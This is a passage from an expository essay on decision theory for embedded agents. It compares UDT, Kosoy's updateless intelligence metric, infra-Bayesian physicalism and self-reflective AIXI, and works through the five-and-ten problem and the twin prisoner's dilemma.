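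Dai's strongest point is that finding one's own algorithm in the world is a case of a more general task. But UDT relies on M for that task, and neither McAllister's formula nor Dai's argument includes a method for calculating M. The five-and-ten problem makes this gap serious, because M has to give sensible probabilities for maps that the algorithm provably doesn't implement.

### The updateless intelligence metric

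Kosoy joined the same discussion with a proposal that fills in several of the missing parts. Her *updateless intelligence metric* scores programs for an abstract robot, which might be a universal Turing machine with input channels. In outline, the score of a program q is

I(q) = E(T) E(D) E(L) [ U(Y) | the robot in X runs q ]

This formula involves two universes. X is an ideal universe where the robot's hardware always works as specified and no anvil can damage it. T is a random program that generates X, restricted to programs that respect the hardware's rules. Y is the physical universe, where the robot may break, and D is a random program that generates it. For both T and D, shorter programs are more likely. The utility U depends only on Y. The two universes have no causal contact, so the choice of q matters only through what it logically implies about Y.

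The third average, E(L), covers those logical implications. For each binary digit of the utility, Kosoy imagines generating a proof by tossing coins. She compares the chance of getting a proof that q implies the digit is 1 with the chance of getting a proof that q implies it is 0. If the only proof for 1 is 20 bits long and the only proof for 0 is 23 bits long, the chances are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻²³, so the digit is 1 with probability 8/9.

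Both proofs can exist only if the robot does not actually run q, since a false assumption implies everything. The metric thus replaces 0/0 with a comparison of proof lengths. This helps when the genuine proof is short, but Demski and Garrabrant's warning about complicated universes applies here too, because in such a universe a spurious proof may be shorter. Kosoy herself wrote that getting past Löb's theorem would require a more sophisticated model of logical uncertainty.

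The metric specifies a prior over universes, and it accounts for limited computing resources because q has to run on a particular robot. It also requires a utility function defined for every possible universe. For an agent that values gliders in the Game of Life, Kosoy suggests reading any universe as a grid of cells, counting gliders where the cells obey the game's rules, and valuing the remaining cells by some other rule.

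### Asking which computations the universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposed a different way to connect programs with physics. Its hypotheses describe the universe without reference to the agent's point of view. In Filan's interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the agent searches such a universe for places where its own source code is running. The agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

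She illustrates the advantage with a towel thrown over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. An agent in the separate model may take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because "all pixels black" is a very short description of its input. In a model of the whole universe, the same hypothesis would have to include a description that distinguishes one camera from countless other objects. This makes it very complicated, so it gets very little weight.

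Each hypothesis has a set of physical states and a joint belief about those states and program outputs. The belief is infra-Bayesian, so it can leave some things open instead of giving them probabilities. A calculation called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

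Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which. A lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total. The probability that the universe isn't running the program is then at most 0.3. If the lamp had the same chance of being on in both cases, the overlap would be 1 and the lamp would provide no evidence that anything runs the program. The transform can't prove that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the physics might show that it is.

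Ordinary probabilities wouldn't work here. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy points out that asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2 always gets the answer yes. An agent that is certain of an output can no longer ask what physics would look like if the output were different.

The hypothesis leaves the outputs of some programs open, including the agent's own. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its code follows that policy, and takes the worst expected result among them. In the five-and-ten problem, every possibility in which A outputs 10 is one with ten dollars. If the hypothesis had already fixed the output at 5, no possibilities would remain, and the formalism would treat taking the 10 as perfect.

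A UDT agent is responsible for every copy of itself, including copies started with false memories, but Kosoy and Appel's agent is responsible only for histories in which the universe really ran its code at each earlier step. They add this restriction because an agent can't learn from experience unless it can trust its memory. They call the definition tentative.

Kosoy thinks the strongest objection is that the theory only allows goals under which running more computations never makes things worse. If an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room, experiencing both must be at least as good as experiencing either one, and experiencing neither must be the worst case. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad, however miserable the copy is. Yet people can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse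 than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the theory may be flawed, or that one should accept the conclusion.

### Staying uncertain of one's own action

The simpler, evidential answer is that an agent never divides by zero if it never becomes completely certain of its action. Wyeth makes this point about self-reflective AIXI, whose prior gives every finite history of actions and percepts some positive probability, so even an agent that reads its own source code can condition on doing something else. Wyeth considers it an open problem what happens when learning pushes an action's probability very close to zero.

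A conditional probability can be well defined and still mislead, as the example of the two islands showed. Suppose an agent choosing between 5 and 10 dollars gives itself a one-in-a-million chance of taking the 10. Nine tenths of that chance comes from cases where a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits and it drops the money. Given that it takes the 10, it expects only 0.1 × 10 = 1 dollar, so it takes the 5. *Embedded Agency* has a similar example, in which an agent always turns left because it believes that it would turn right only if it were insane.

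Logical inductors, the market-based reasoners described earlier, have the same weakness when an agent uses their prices to choose actions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that exploits it. The trader bets that an action would turn out badly, which makes the action look bad, so the agent avoids it. Because the agent never takes the action, the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round.

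One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at moments it can't predict, so that it has real data about all of them. But these data come from surprise actions, and the same action may have different results when the agent takes it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, interviewed by someone who can read the applicant's source code. A rare random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so stealing would look profitable in the data, even though an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would never get the job.

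### Playing against an exact copy

The theories differ more clearly in the twin prisoner's dilemma, described earlier. Here both copies get the same input, and the first number in each cell is the row player's score.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that uses causal decision theory reasons that its action can't affect its copy. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by 1 point whatever p is, so the agent and its copy both defect and get 1 point each. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* criticises causal decision theory for treating the agent's decision as if it had no causes, like free will in a dualist theory.

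An evidential chooser cooperates because its own action is evidence about its copy's action, so it compares the 2 points from mutual cooperation with the 1 point from mutual defection. An updateless chooser makes the same comparison, but it does so by considering what happens if the program it shares with its copy outputs each action.

The evidential argument depends on where the agent's uncertainty about its own action comes from. Suppose the agent is sure that its program selects "cooperate", but each robot's hardware independently reverses 1 percent of its commands. If the agent defects, its own hardware must have failed, and the copy has probably still cooperated. Defecting then appears worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, and cooperating only 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The evidential chooser correctly favors cooperating only if at least about half of its small chance of defecting comes from doubt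 about what the shared program selects. An updateless chooser varies the program's output directly, so the faults hardly affect its comparison.

Evidential and updateless choosers also act differently if one player sees the other's move. Suppose a fair coin decides which copy moves first, and the second copy sees that move before choosing. An evidential second mover that sees cooperation can learn nothing more about its copy from its own action, so it defects to get 3 points instead of 2. The first mover can foresee this and defects too, so each gets 1 point. A causal chooser does the same. The updateless chooser picks a complete plan before it knows its role.

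| Shared plan | First mover | Second mover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, and answer cooperation with cooperation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate first, but answer cooperation with defection | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Defect first, and answer defection with cooperation | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Defect first, and answer defection with defection | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It chooses the first plan, and so gives up a certain extra point whenever it moves second.

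Many philosophers would call that irrational. Wolfgang Schwarz argues for their view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of a close relative of UDT, with a game involving two transparent boxes. The first always holds $1,000, and the second holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box. The player sees the contents before choosing, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. Yet people who take only the second box usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, even though people disposed to choose irrationally end up richer in this game.

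Much of this dispute is about whether to evaluate the action or the program that produces it. The second mover does better by defecting if only the action is left to choose, but the first plan is clearly best for someone choosing the program that both copies will run. A designer chooses the program, so Schwarz's argument gives a designer little reason to build a robot that defects against its copies. The argument has more force against the claim that a person already looking at two full boxes should leave one behind.

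Exact copies are also the easy case. When two agents are only similar, *Embedded Agency* suggests that one agent's "logical control" over the other should fall sharply as they become less similar, but Demski and Garrabrant don't know how to calculate this.

### Which of these can be run?

| Approach | Is there a procedure? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search with the chicken rule | Yes, with a limit on proof length | Fails when two such agents have to predict each other |
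| Logical inductor with random exploration | Yes, but very slow | Learns the effects of surprise actions |
| UDT | Only once someone supplies M | No agreed way to calculate M |
| Updateless intelligence metric | No, it only ranks programs | No method for finding the best program |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | In outline, by brute force | No efficient algorithm or guarantee about learning |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Only as a limit | No way to tell when the approximation is good enough |

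UDT would be hard to run even with a perfect M. An agent with a 10-bit input and two actions has 1,024 possible inputs, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸) maps from inputs to actions to compare. Kosoy said she couldn't write down the best program of a given length, although her metric determines which one it is.

Kosoy and Appel also define a score for an agent's source code, based on how rarely a randomly chosen policy does at least as well. If one policy in 1,024 does, the score is 10 bits. They found no obvious equivalent of AIXI with an infinite score, but they expect that for any finite score, an agent that achieves it exists. Such an agent could use quining to obtain its own code and try policies one after another until it found one good enough.
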